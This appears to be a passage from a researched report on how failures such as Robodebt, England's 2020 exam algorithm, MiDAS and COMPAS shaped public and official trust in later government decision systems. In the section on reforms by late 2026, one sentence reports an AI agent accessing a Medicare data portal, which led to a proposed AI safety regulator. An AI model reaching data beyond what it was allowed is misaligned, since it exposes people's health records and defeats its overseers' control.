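Critics of government AI nevertheless cite Robodebt, with some good reasons. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, notes that automated decisions need not involve AI but raise many of the same concerns, including error, discrimination, transparency and accountability. Laura Davy, a public policy researcher at the Australian National University, goes further in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Davy argues that, whether or not a system uses AI, what matters is whether the people affected can see how it works, whether professionals can use their judgement, and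 whether anyone has to answer for the results.

Robodebt may be a better warning about AI than a failed AI system would be. A few payslips were enough to show its error, yet the scheme ran for about four years. An agency that could not or would not notice an arithmetic mistake is unlikely to notice a subtle bias in a model with thousands of learned parameters. This argument is weak when applied to a hospital's scanning software, or to a department that has since changed how it tests its systems.

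Senior public servants have also been hesitant to use generative AI in services that deal directly with the public, partly because of what they learned from Robodebt. They have been more willing to use it for internal work that involves no sensitive data. This is far spillover, since a chatbot and an averaging rule have almost nothing in common technically, but it occurred among officials rather than the public.

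### "Robo aged care"

Critics have compared Robodebt with at least two later systems, which resemble each other more than either resembles Robodebt.

| | Robodebt | Aged-care assessment tool | Disability budget tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recover past benefit payments | Set the level of home-care funding | Calculate support budgets |
| Technique | A written rule | Written rules | Possibly written rules; weights not public |
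| Human contact before the result | None in individual cases | Interview at home | Assessment by a person |
| Position in late 2026 | Ended in 2019 | In use, with a limited review route planned | Going ahead |

Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much subsidised home care older Australians receive. An assessor visits the person and enters information about mobility, cognition and daily life. The tool converts this information into scores and uses rules to assign the person to one of eight funding levels. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

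Until 1 November 2025, assessors could overrule the Support at Home algorithm's results. They can now do so only in a few predefined circumstances. The government decided on this change in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* That was within about a year of the Royal Commission's report, so any caution about chatbots that officials had learned from Robodebt did not extend to this tool. A person who disputes a result can ask for a review, which may take up to 90 days. According to Chaney's paper, the reviewer can only reassess the person and run the tool again.

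Politicians and a government adviser compared the aged care algorithm to Robodebt. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked about "robo aged care" in parliament in February 2026, as Egan (2026) reported in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. She complained that experienced clinicians could not override the algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, made the comparison for the same reason, according to Aged Care Guide.

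Davy thinks the comparison "doesn't quite work", because Robodebt sent debt notices with no human involvement in individual cases, whereas an aged-care assessor sits down with the person. Robodebt also broke the law it was supposed to apply, while the aged-care tool's rigidity comes partly from the law itself, which gives assessors no authority to substitute their own decision. A court could therefore stop a failure like Robodebt by enforcing existing legislation, but parliament would probably have to change the legislation to fix the aged-care tool's rigidity.

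Errors by the aged-care tool are also harder to prove than Robodebt's. Payslips can establish a person's fortnightly income, but how much help an 85-year-old with early dementia needs is a judgement on which two competent assessors could disagree. The need for judgement also strengthens the case for letting someone depart from the tool's score.

There is little evidence of how often the tool makes mistakes. By late March 2026, about 800 people had asked for reviews, and Ageing Australia, an industry body, had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Neither figure gives an error rate, because people may complain about correct decisions that give them less than they hoped for, and frail people may not complain when a decision is wrong. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, defended the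 reforms by saying that the previous system had misallocated A$4 billion. Even if that is true, the new system may also be misallocating money, in different ways.

Some of the anger probably had nothing to do with the algorithm. In October 2025, just before assessors lost their override, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. The average wait was 53.5 days. Older people who had waited that long for too little money would have had reason to complain however they were assessed.

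In mid-2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore human override despite opposition from the governing Labor Party, and Rae then promised human oversight of contested results (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). In August, the day after a critical television investigation, the Senate backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). The motion did not bind the government, which kept the tool.

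Party politics makes it harder to read these votes as a sign of public distrust. The Coalition, which was in power during Robodebt, co-sponsored the override bill, while Labor, which set up the Royal Commission, voted against it. Both sides may have been sincere, but opposition parties have reason to attack a government's unpopular system whatever happened a decade earlier, and the senators had specific complaints about this one.

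The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, made the most useful comparison with Robodebt in a report of 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably and had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations. One was that people should be able to request a review of an automated decision, get a plain explanation of it, and look up the rules and algorithms behind it. The other was that some organisation should monitor and audit automated decisions. This comparison treats Robodebt as a source of standards that an official can check a system against without distrusting algorithms in general.

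The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had apparently not tested the version that now makes binding decisions, which may explain why Aged Care Guide reported, from a Senate hearing, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its rollout.

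The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it is not yet clear whether outside experts can use it to reproduce results. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due in January 2027, and an independent review of the tool is due to report in the first half of that year. The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation to give officials a legal power to substitute a decision. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called in late November for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool.

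### Disability support budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with disabilities. It is moving towards using tools to calculate a person's budget after an assessment of their needs, an approach critics call "robo-planning". Davy considers this the closest parallel to the aged-care tool because both turn a person's circumstances into scores by a method that outsiders cannot fully examine.

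Chaney objects mainly to the appeals process. Under the plan, a person could appeal a budget to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews federal decisions, but the tribunal could only send the case back for another assessment and another run of the tool. If the tool's weights were wrong for someone with a rare combination of disabilities, each new run would repeat the error. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, could ask a court to declare the method unlawful.

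The comparison with Robodebt evidently did not stop the NDIS bill, which passed in August 2026. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, an article for the independent news site Michael West, reported denials about automation and the role of Palantir, an American data-analysis company.

By then, disability advocates could point to a more recent failure, the aged-care tool. People with Disability Australia's *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments* supported the Senate's motion on the tool and warned the government against repeating the same mistakes in the NDIS. The aged-care tool is a much closer comparison than Robodebt because it and the NDIS tools share a purpose, a general method and a ban on overriding the result. Older people's experience is therefore evidence about what disabled people can expect. Attributing all distrust of the NDIS tools to Robodebt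 would overstate how long the effect of one failure lasts, because newer failures have given people more reasons for distrust.

### What Australians said about government AI

Most of these comparisons came from politicians and advocates, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary citizens think. The federal government collected some evidence for *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?*, a long-term insights briefing that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had published by October 2023. The briefing drew on workshops and focus groups with people from 15 community organisations, nine bodies representing academia, industry and youth, and 16 government agencies.

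It also used two surveys, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of survey results* describes. One went to a representative sample of Australians, and the other was an open online survey in which people could answer in their own words. The representative survey can support estimates for the whole population. The open one is less suited to that, because people who choose to respond to a government consultation are unlikely to be typical, but it is better for finding out what reasons people give.

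Macdonald (2023) reported in *The more you know about AI, the more likely you will trust* that only about 12% of people with no knowledge of AI were likely to trust the government to use it to speed up services, and that trust rose with knowledge. One explanation is that people who cannot tell an averaging rule from a learned model distrust both because of Robodebt. But people who know more about AI may also be younger, better paid or less likely to be on benefits, and may have trusted the government more to begin with.

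Many respondents wanted public services that met their needs and were efficient, timely and reliable, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. By that standard, a government can earn trust in AI by providing better services, even after a bad scheme. Another contributor objected to starting with the technology and asked, "what do I want my government service to be?"

The surveys cannot show how Robodebt affected these opinions. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet commissioned them partly because little was known about trust in the government's use of AI, so there was no good earlier measurement to compare them with. The briefing came about four years after the scheme ended, and after the Royal Commission had reported.

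In Chaney's survey of the Perth constituency of Curtin, which received 761 responses, one constituent wrote that "Until prosecutions occur for Robodebt, no Australian will feel comfortable" with automated decisions in government. This person's distrust seems to be about impunity, so a more accurate algorithm would not reduce it. The claim about every Australian is too strong, because another constituent was comfortable with automating decisions that rest on fixed criteria and objected only to AI as the sole judge where discretion was needed. Robodebt could have passed that test, since it looked like simple arithmetic.

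More than 80% of Chaney's respondents were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions. Nearly 85% wanted human oversight of every decision, and the rest wanted it for complex ones. These figures are a poor guide to national opinion because the respondents came from one constituency and chose to answer an MP campaigning for stricter rules, while the aged-care tool was in the news. The survey also includes no comparison with people who had never heard of Robodebt.

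### Reforms by late 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a new or expanded body to audit them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The government could accept this without promising to legislate. Chaney has since described it as a recommendation for a legislated framework, which is stronger than what the commission asked for.

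More than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions in federal agencies. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government again listed a framework for these decisions among its priorities, with the Attorney-General in charge, as Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

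Policy on AI moved faster. Since December 2025 federal agencies have had to follow a revised policy that requires impact assessments, accountable officials and an internal register of AI uses. Because the policy applies only to AI, Chaney points out, it excludes most automated government decisions, including those of the aged-care tool, and would not have covered Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide does cover rule-based systems, but agencies don't have to follow it. People cite Robodebt as an argument against AI, but it was a rule-based system, and the rules for such systems are mostly voluntary.

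A few smaller reforms apply to rule-based systems. From 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make with personal information, and what information the programs use. In May, the privacy regulator was still gathering views on how to apply this duty (OAIC, *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper*, 2026). The duty should help journalists and lawyers find systems worth examining, but a general statement in a privacy policy does not tell a claimant that a computer decided their case.

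New legislation also faces closer scrutiny. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) warns officials that Senate committees will ask whether a bill lets a computer make discretionary decisions, or apply fixed criteria where each case should be judged on its merits. These questions are central to the dispute over aged care, but they came too late to affect the act that introduced the tool.

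Chaney introduced a broader bill on 7 September 2026, saying it would ensure "there is not a repeat of the Robodebt scandal". According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would cover significant automated actions by federal bodies. Agencies would have to assess risks in advance, tell people when a decision was automated, explain it, and let a person override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and give the Ombudsman power to audit. OPAX listed it as before parliament on the day of its introduction. As a private member's bill, it has little chance of passing without government support.

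Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) argues that parliament has been fixing one broken system at a time. The planned aged-care review route is an example, since it would not help people with disputed NDIS budgets. A general law would have drawbacks too. One of Chaney's constituents, who wanted a right of appeal to a real person, worried that people would appeal every decision and clog the system.

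Parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In November the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). If the regulator's powers extend only to AI, it will not be able to act on another scheme like Robodebt, which did not use AI.

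## British exam grades and American fraud and sentencing tools

A government advisory body polled the public about algorithms a few weeks before England's exam regulator withdrew its grading model in August 2020, and polled again in October. The polls show only a small rise in opposition. The Dutch and Australian records have no measurement from just before a failure. The American cases have no such poll either, but they offer more later systems to compare. Officials or voters stopped some of these systems, and many others spread.

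### How England graded students who sat no exams

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. For every student in every subject, teachers then supplied the grade they thought the student would have got and the student's rank within the school. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the interim report from the regulator, Ofqual, explains that teachers are better at ranking students than at estimating grades. Their estimates were generous and would have put 65% of A-levels, the exams that decide university places, at grade B or above, compared with 51.1% in 2019. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day.

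For most classes the model therefore ignored the teachers' grades and used only their rankings. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject, then gave them out in rank order. In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's students had achieved a B or better over the previous three years. The model compared the exam results that this year's class had achieved at 16 with those of the earlier classes. On national patterns, 38.3% of the earlier students and 43.9% of the new ones would be expected to reach a B. The new class looked stronger, so, leaving aside a correction for missing records, the prediction rose to

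42.7% + (43.9% − 38.3%) = 48.3%.

In a class of 31, that is 15 students. Before a final national adjustment to the grade boundaries, the 15 students whom teachers had ranked highest got at least a B, and the sixteenth got a C or lower, however good their work was. A student's grade depended heavily on earlier students' results at the same school. According to the Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco*, this particularly affected strong students in weak schools and students in fast-improving schools.

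Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results don't reliably predict the next ones. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of this year's entries and past entries, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Students got their teachers' grades if this figure was below 5, the model's grades if it was above 15, and a mix of the two in between. A school with 8 students this year and 24 in the earlier years had a figure of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − 12) ÷ (15 − 5) = 30%.

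This was statistically sensible, but it let small classes keep the generous grades that large classes lost. In Latin, which few students take, the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In maths the difference was 0.4 points. Compared with 2019, the share at A or above rose by 4.7 points in fee-paying schools and by 0.3 points in sixth-form and further-education colleges. Ofqual tested whether the gaps between social groups had changed from previous years and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. However, a strong student in a weak school could get the wrong grade without changing those gaps.

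The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, mostly by a single grade, and raised 2.2%. Students received their results on 13 August. Ofqual (2020) announced a change of policy on 17 August, and under its *Changes to awarding GCSE, AS, A level, EPQ, AEA summer 2020*, students kept the higher of the teacher's and the model's grades. Ofqual had consulted on its approach in April, but Prospect's *What the A-level debacle teaches us about algorithms and government* argues that the public could not assess the algorithm until results day, when it was too late to improve it.

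Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed "a mutant algorithm", but much of the blame also lies with the aim ministers had set. They had directed Ofqual to keep national results, as far as possible, close to those of earlier years. Because teachers' estimates were so high, any method that met this aim, including a panel of human moderators, would have had to lower a very large number of grades.

### British opinion before and after

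The best-known poll came from BCS, the professional body for computing. YouGov surveyed 2,076 adults for BCS between 28 August and 1 September, according to Research Live's *Most UK adults do not trust algorithms*. BCS's *The public don't trust computer algorithms to make decisions about them* reports that 53% had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms when making judgements about them. Only 7% trusted the education sector to use algorithms, against 17% for the National Health Service and 16% for financial services.

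BCS published no comparable figure from before the exam results, so the poll can't show whether 53% was high or normal. The wording may also have influenced the answers, because YouGov first showed everyone a description of algorithms. The Voice, a British newspaper, printed a description with the results. It mentioned benefit claims and health care, then said that algorithms had "come to prominence" through the exam results and concern about their accuracy and fairness. If respondents saw this text, YouGov reminded them of the failure just before asking about trust.

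The detailed answers also don't fit the simple explanation that the exam model caused the distrust. Education shared last place with social services and the armed forces, which had nothing to do with exams. People aged 18 to 24 were closest in age to the students who had lost grades, yet 16% of them trusted algorithms in education, compared with 5% of people over 55.

Unlike BCS, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, had an earlier poll for comparison. It commissioned polls of more than 2,000 adults in late July and again in mid-October. CDEI's *Public trust and transparency* (2020) reports that the share of people aware that algorithms might support decisions about them rose from 57% to 62%. Among those aware, the share who objected in principle rose from 19% to 23%. CDEI concluded that this "doesn't suggest a step change in public attitudes".

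Chance alone would rarely produce a 4-point difference with samples of this size, though the true rise could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. Part of the rise could come from people who had only just heard of algorithms, because the pollsters asked only people with some awareness of them. But for these newcomers to account for the whole rise, about 70% of them would have had to object. More likely, opinion also shifted slightly among other people.

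The poll question may have hidden a larger change. It asked whether people minded a machine supporting a decision about them as long as the decision was fair and accurate, according to the polling appendix to CDEI's *Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). Somebody who concluded in August that algorithms are never fair could still say in October that they wouldn't mind a fair one. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) expressed concern that the exam results had damaged confidence in statistical models. CDEI's polls can't rule that out, but they do count against the idea that millions of people turned against algorithms on principle.

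### What British public bodies stopped and what they kept

The clearest retreat from algorithms was in exam grading itself. When the pandemic prevented exams again in 2021, the government let teachers decide the grades, as described in The Next Web's *UK government puts trust in teachers not algorithms on 2021 exam results*. The same government was deciding how to do the same task, so this is not spillover to other systems.

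That autumn Conservative MPs also applied the phrase "mutant algorithm" to a formula for how many homes each district should plan for, and in December ministers revised the formula to place more of the new homes in large cities. Many of these MPs represented districts where the formula called for far more houses, so they would have had reason to object even without the exam failure. The failure gave them a memorable name for the formula, much as Robodebt did for critics of Australia's aged-care tool.

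An opinion piece in The MJ claimed that the exam fiasco had driven councils to scrap algorithms for detecting benefit fraud. But some councils may have stopped using them before the exam results, and The Conversation's *Not just A-levels* attributes the decisions to errors and bias that a number of authorities had encountered. The article also says the Home Office abandoned its visa algorithm while facing a court case.

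Many councils kept using automated decision tools. A Guardian investigation in October 2020 found that 100 of 229 councils had used or were using them, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The campaign group Big Brother Watch later claimed that councils' algorithms had secretly given 540,000 benefit applicants fraud risk scores, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Campaign group calls for public register of algorithms used by councils*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, looked into such tools and found no evidence that they had harmed claimants. Its *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities* adds that many suppliers described their products as simple algorithms for reducing paperwork, with no machine learning.

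The use of algorithms grew at national level. From 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the British welfare system, set aside about £70 million over three years for data analysis to tackle fraud and error. It used a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans for new claimants awaiting their first payment, and developed models for other kinds of fraud. In 2024 the department's own analysis found that the advances model flagged people at significantly different rates depending on their age, nationality, disability status and marital status. The department kept the model, pointing out that staff make the final decision.

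This is hard to reconcile with a general loss of official confidence after 2020. Benefit fraud and error had risen sharply during the pandemic, which gave the department a strong financial motive. Claimants were also in a much weaker position than the exam students. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could soon compare them with their teachers' estimates. A claimant whose payment is late has no obvious way to know that a model caused the delay, or that others are affected.

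### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports of their work and pay with employers' records. When they didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If it received no answer within ten days, the system could find the person guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

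The software created some of the disagreements. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Robodebt made the same mistake with yearly income two years later. No evidence has emerged that Robodebt's designers knew about Michigan, and the scheme would have been better if they had.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement, and reversed 93% of them. That error rate applies only to these accusations, not to all the claims the system judged. Staff had played some part in another group of findings, and about 44% of those were still wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much staff involvement reduced errors.

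The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, and the legislature reduced the penalties in 2017. Claimants sued in 2015, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million that year. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of cancelled government systems, points out that Michigan and Australia both made people prove their innocence and continued their schemes for years after reviews and press reports had exposed the harm.

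Michigan kept MiDAS for handling claims and removed only the automatic accusations. Other states later used automated fraud checks, especially when criminals targeted unemployment benefits during the pandemic. California stopped payment on about 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged as suspicious, and the state's Legislative Analyst later reported that some 600,000 of them were legitimate. California's use of the software suggests that Michigan's failure had not made officials elsewhere cautious about this kind of tool.

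### Arkansas's cut in care hours

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm, which used a nurse's answers to a long questionnaire to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours that the nurse could no longer increase. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours of care a week, and the algorithm cut this to about 32 although her condition had not improved.

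The state argued that the new method treated people with the same needs alike, which nurses had not always done. This was a legitimate aim, and some people's hours went up. But when lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas questioned state officials in court, none could readily explain how the algorithm reached its results. The case also revealed errors in the software, which did not properly account for diabetes or cerebral palsy.

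In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because the department had not properly notified the public of the change. As with SyRI in the Netherlands, the decision was not based on how often the algorithm was wrong. Arkansas later switched to a schedule of standard times for each care task. Other states kept using similar assessment-based formulas.

Distrust spread from this case through Kevin De Liban, one of the lawyers, who represented the Arkansas claimants. He later founded an organisation that opposes harmful uses of AI on people with low incomes, and in 2024 he wrote a report on AI in public benefits and other areas. In *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2025) relies on that report to criticise the federal government's plans to use AI against fraud. Chen also cites Indiana,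 which in 2009 cancelled a $1 billion contract to modernise its welfare system after more than a million residents had lost benefits or been refused them. These failures gave opponents arguments against later systems, but the federal government went ahead with what Chen calls an "AI-first" strategy. Researchers have also used the Arkansas and Michigan stories in experiments on whether ordinary people generalise from one failure to another.

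### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

COMPAS scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on their criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy) reports that at least four American states have used it for bail hearings and sentencing. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years.

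| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those scored medium or high risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have received a low score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores predicted about equally well for both groups. The last row supports this, since a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both.

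Both sides' arithmetic was correct. Suppose that 510 of 1,000 people in one group and 390 of 1,000 in another will reoffend, as in Broward County. Suppose also that a score has only two levels, and that 60% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers reoffend in either group. Then 700 people in the first group and 300 in the second must score high.

In the first group, 280 of the 700 high scorers will not reoffend. They are 57% of the 490 people in that group who will not reoffend. In the second group, 120 of the 610 people who will not reoffend get a high score, or 20%. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore almost three times as likely to get a high score in the first group as in the second, even though a high score indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

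Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues, proved in 2016 that this conflict arises whenever two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. No score can then mean the same for both groups and also make both kinds of error equally often in each, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. A judge may want a score that means the same for everyone, while a defendant who would never reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly rated high risk. Some of the difference between 51% and 39% may also reflect closer policing of Black neighbourhoods rather than crime, and neither measure addresses this.

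COMPAS is an unusual case because its problem was not a programming error that a competent rival could avoid. It therefore gives citizens good reason to ask the same question about any other risk score, and equally good reason to ask it about judges, who also have to predict what defendants will do.

American courts and lawmakers kept risk scores in use. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS at sentencing if they received written warnings about its limits and did not let the score decide the sentence. In December 2018, Congress passed the First Step Act with support from both parties. The act required the Justice Department to assess the risk of every federal prisoner, and the department built a new tool called PATTERN to do this. Prisoners with low scores can earn earlier release, which may help explain why politicians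 who wanted fewer people in prison accepted a risk score.

Ozer and colleagues' experiments suggest that the public may not judge bad advice differently when it comes from an algorithm. In the first experiment, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the judge slightly more for following an algorithm's advice than for deciding alone, but this difference disappeared in a new sample. Overall, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer made no significant difference.

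### Bail reform and Proposition 25

Reformers had once promoted risk scores as a way to end cash bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they can't pay. One popular tool, the Public Safety Assessment, differs a good deal from COMPAS. It adds up points for nine published factors, such as age and missed court dates, and needs no interview. New Jersey adopted it statewide in January 2017, within a year of ProPublica's investigation, and largely stopped using cash bail.

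Opinion among reformers then changed. In July 2018 more than 100 civil-rights and community organisations signed a statement against using such tools to decide who stays in jail before trial. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had recommended them for years, withdrew its support in February 2020. The groups argued that all of these tools rely on records of arrests and convictions that reflect racially unequal policing, so a simpler or more open tool would have the same problem. This gave them a reason to oppose the tools beyond the label they shared with COMPAS, the best-known example. The groups were also responding to newer research and to people who had been through the system.

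A 2018 California law would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law by voting no on Proposition 25.

Distrust of algorithms clearly played some part in the campaign. Opponents warned that computer models would discriminate against minorities and the poor, and the state branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sided with them. Human Rights Watch wanted to end cash bail but opposed the measure because it expected the tools to entrench racial bias and give judges more power to detain people. But opponents also said that the law would endanger the public and cost taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and bail companies paid for most of their campaign.

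The ballot recorded no reasons, so a no vote could mean any of these things. Fear of crime probably does not fully explain the result, since the same voters rejected a proposal for tougher sentencing by a wider margin. Because the state's courts went on using risk assessments in a pilot programme that had begun before the vote, California kept both cash bail and the algorithms, an outcome almost nobody in the campaign had asked for.

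### Stopped systems, growing systems and missing cases

| Earlier failure | Later system | What happened | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam model | Councils' welfare-fraud tools | Some stopped, many continued | Errors, bias |
| England's exam model | National welfare-fraud models | Use grew | Pandemic losses |
| MiDAS | Fraud checks in other states | Use grew | Pandemic losses |
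| COMPAS | Risk scores in federal prisons | Congress required them | Earlier release for low scorers |
| COMPAS | Risk scores for bail in California | Voters rejected the law; courts kept the tools | Cost, safety, the bail industry |

Use of these systems tended to grow where governments expected to save money and the people affected were poor and scattered. The systems that were stopped had usually faced organised opponents with something specific to use against them, such as a court case or evidence of bias. An earlier scandal may have made these opponents more persuasive, but was rarely enough on its own to stop a system.

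Redden and colleagues' collection of 61 paused or cancelled systems contains better candidates for spillover. In 18 cases, authorities banned a technology before there was any record of their using it. Most of these cases involved facial recognition, which 13 American cities banned over concerns about bias and inaccuracy. A city that bans a tool it has never used must be reacting to evidence from elsewhere. That evidence was about the same technology doing the same task, so this would be near spillover, and it was probably reasonable. Some police forces may have tried the technology without disclosing it, in which case their cities' bans were not purely preventive.

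The collection can't show whether an earlier failure elsewhere contributed to the other cancellations, because it has no category for another system's failure. If an official cancelled a project after reading about Robodebt, the decision would appear under some other heading. Concerns about effectiveness contributed to 31 decisions, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, press investigations to 24 and legal action to 19, with many decisions in several categories.

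How researchers find cases is a more serious problem. Redden and colleagues asked experts for examples and searched the press, government documents and websites, and acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Of the 31 systems that agencies cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had attracted investigative or critical press coverage. People have little reason to write about a failure that caused no controversy, or about a neighbouring agency that heard of a scandal and carried on as before.

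The resulting distortion can be large. Suppose 100 agencies learn of another agency's failure and 10 of them drop a similar system of their own. If the press reports 8 of those cancellations but only 4 of the 90 decisions to continue, a researcher will find 12 cases, two thirds of them cancellations, even though the true rate is one in ten. Some cancellations also go unreported, which makes cancellation seem rarer than it is. Without a full list of the systems that agencies use, nobody can work out which error is larger.

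## Experiments on trust in the algorithm that made the mistake

Experiments avoid the problem of missing cases because researchers decide in advance who will see an algorithm make mistakes and then record how everyone reacts. Most test whether people keep using the algorithm that erred. They involve no second system, so they don't measure spillover, but people who readily forgave an algorithm's mistakes would have little reason to hold them against another one. Participants often start out willing to rely on an algorithm but turn away from it after seeing it err, even when it is still the better choice.

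### Betting on a model after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the effect in *Algorithm Aversion*. They ran five studies in which people could earn money by betting on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, and the model was always the better bet. In the largest study, 1,036 people recruited online forecast how American states would rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. They and the model used the same five facts about each state, including its population rank and its number of major airports.

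The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made ten practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Another saw ten of the model's forecasts and its errors, a third did both, and the control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecast or the model's would determine their bonus for one more state. A perfect forecast paid $1, minus 15 cents for each rank of error.

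The model was off by about four ranks on average and the participants by about eight. Betting on the model would have earned 49 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for betting on oneself. The shares of participants who chose the model come from *Reproducing the original findings*, which recalculated them from the study's raw data and matched the published results.

| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model | States they expected the model to rank perfectly, out of 50 | States they expected to rank perfectly themselves |
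|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 30 | 17 |
| Their own forecasts | 60% | 25 | 8 |
| The model's forecasts | 44% | 15 | 9 |
| Both | 42% | 16 | 9 |
| Actual performance | – | 6 | 2 |

Overall, the share of people who chose the model fell from 57% to 43% when they had seen its forecasts. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly change their choices.

Part of this reaction was reasonable. People with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 states perfectly, when it could manage about 6. People who had seen its forecasts expected about 15, which was still too high but much closer to the truth. People who had seen both sets of forecasts still expected the model, on average, to get nearly twice as many states right as they would, yet most of them made the mistake of betting on themselves.

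The other studies gave similar results. In three of them, participants used application files to forecast how well MBA students had done. In one of these three, they chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, rather than their own, and seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. The effect also held among people who had just seen the model beat the human, although in one of the four studies that tested this, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in some earlier studies of the same kind, so they repeated the airline study with a much larger sample.

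Participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. These results come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the difference is real, caseworkers whose judgement an algorithm replaces should be more averse to it than claimants whose files it processes.

### Before and after the first mistake

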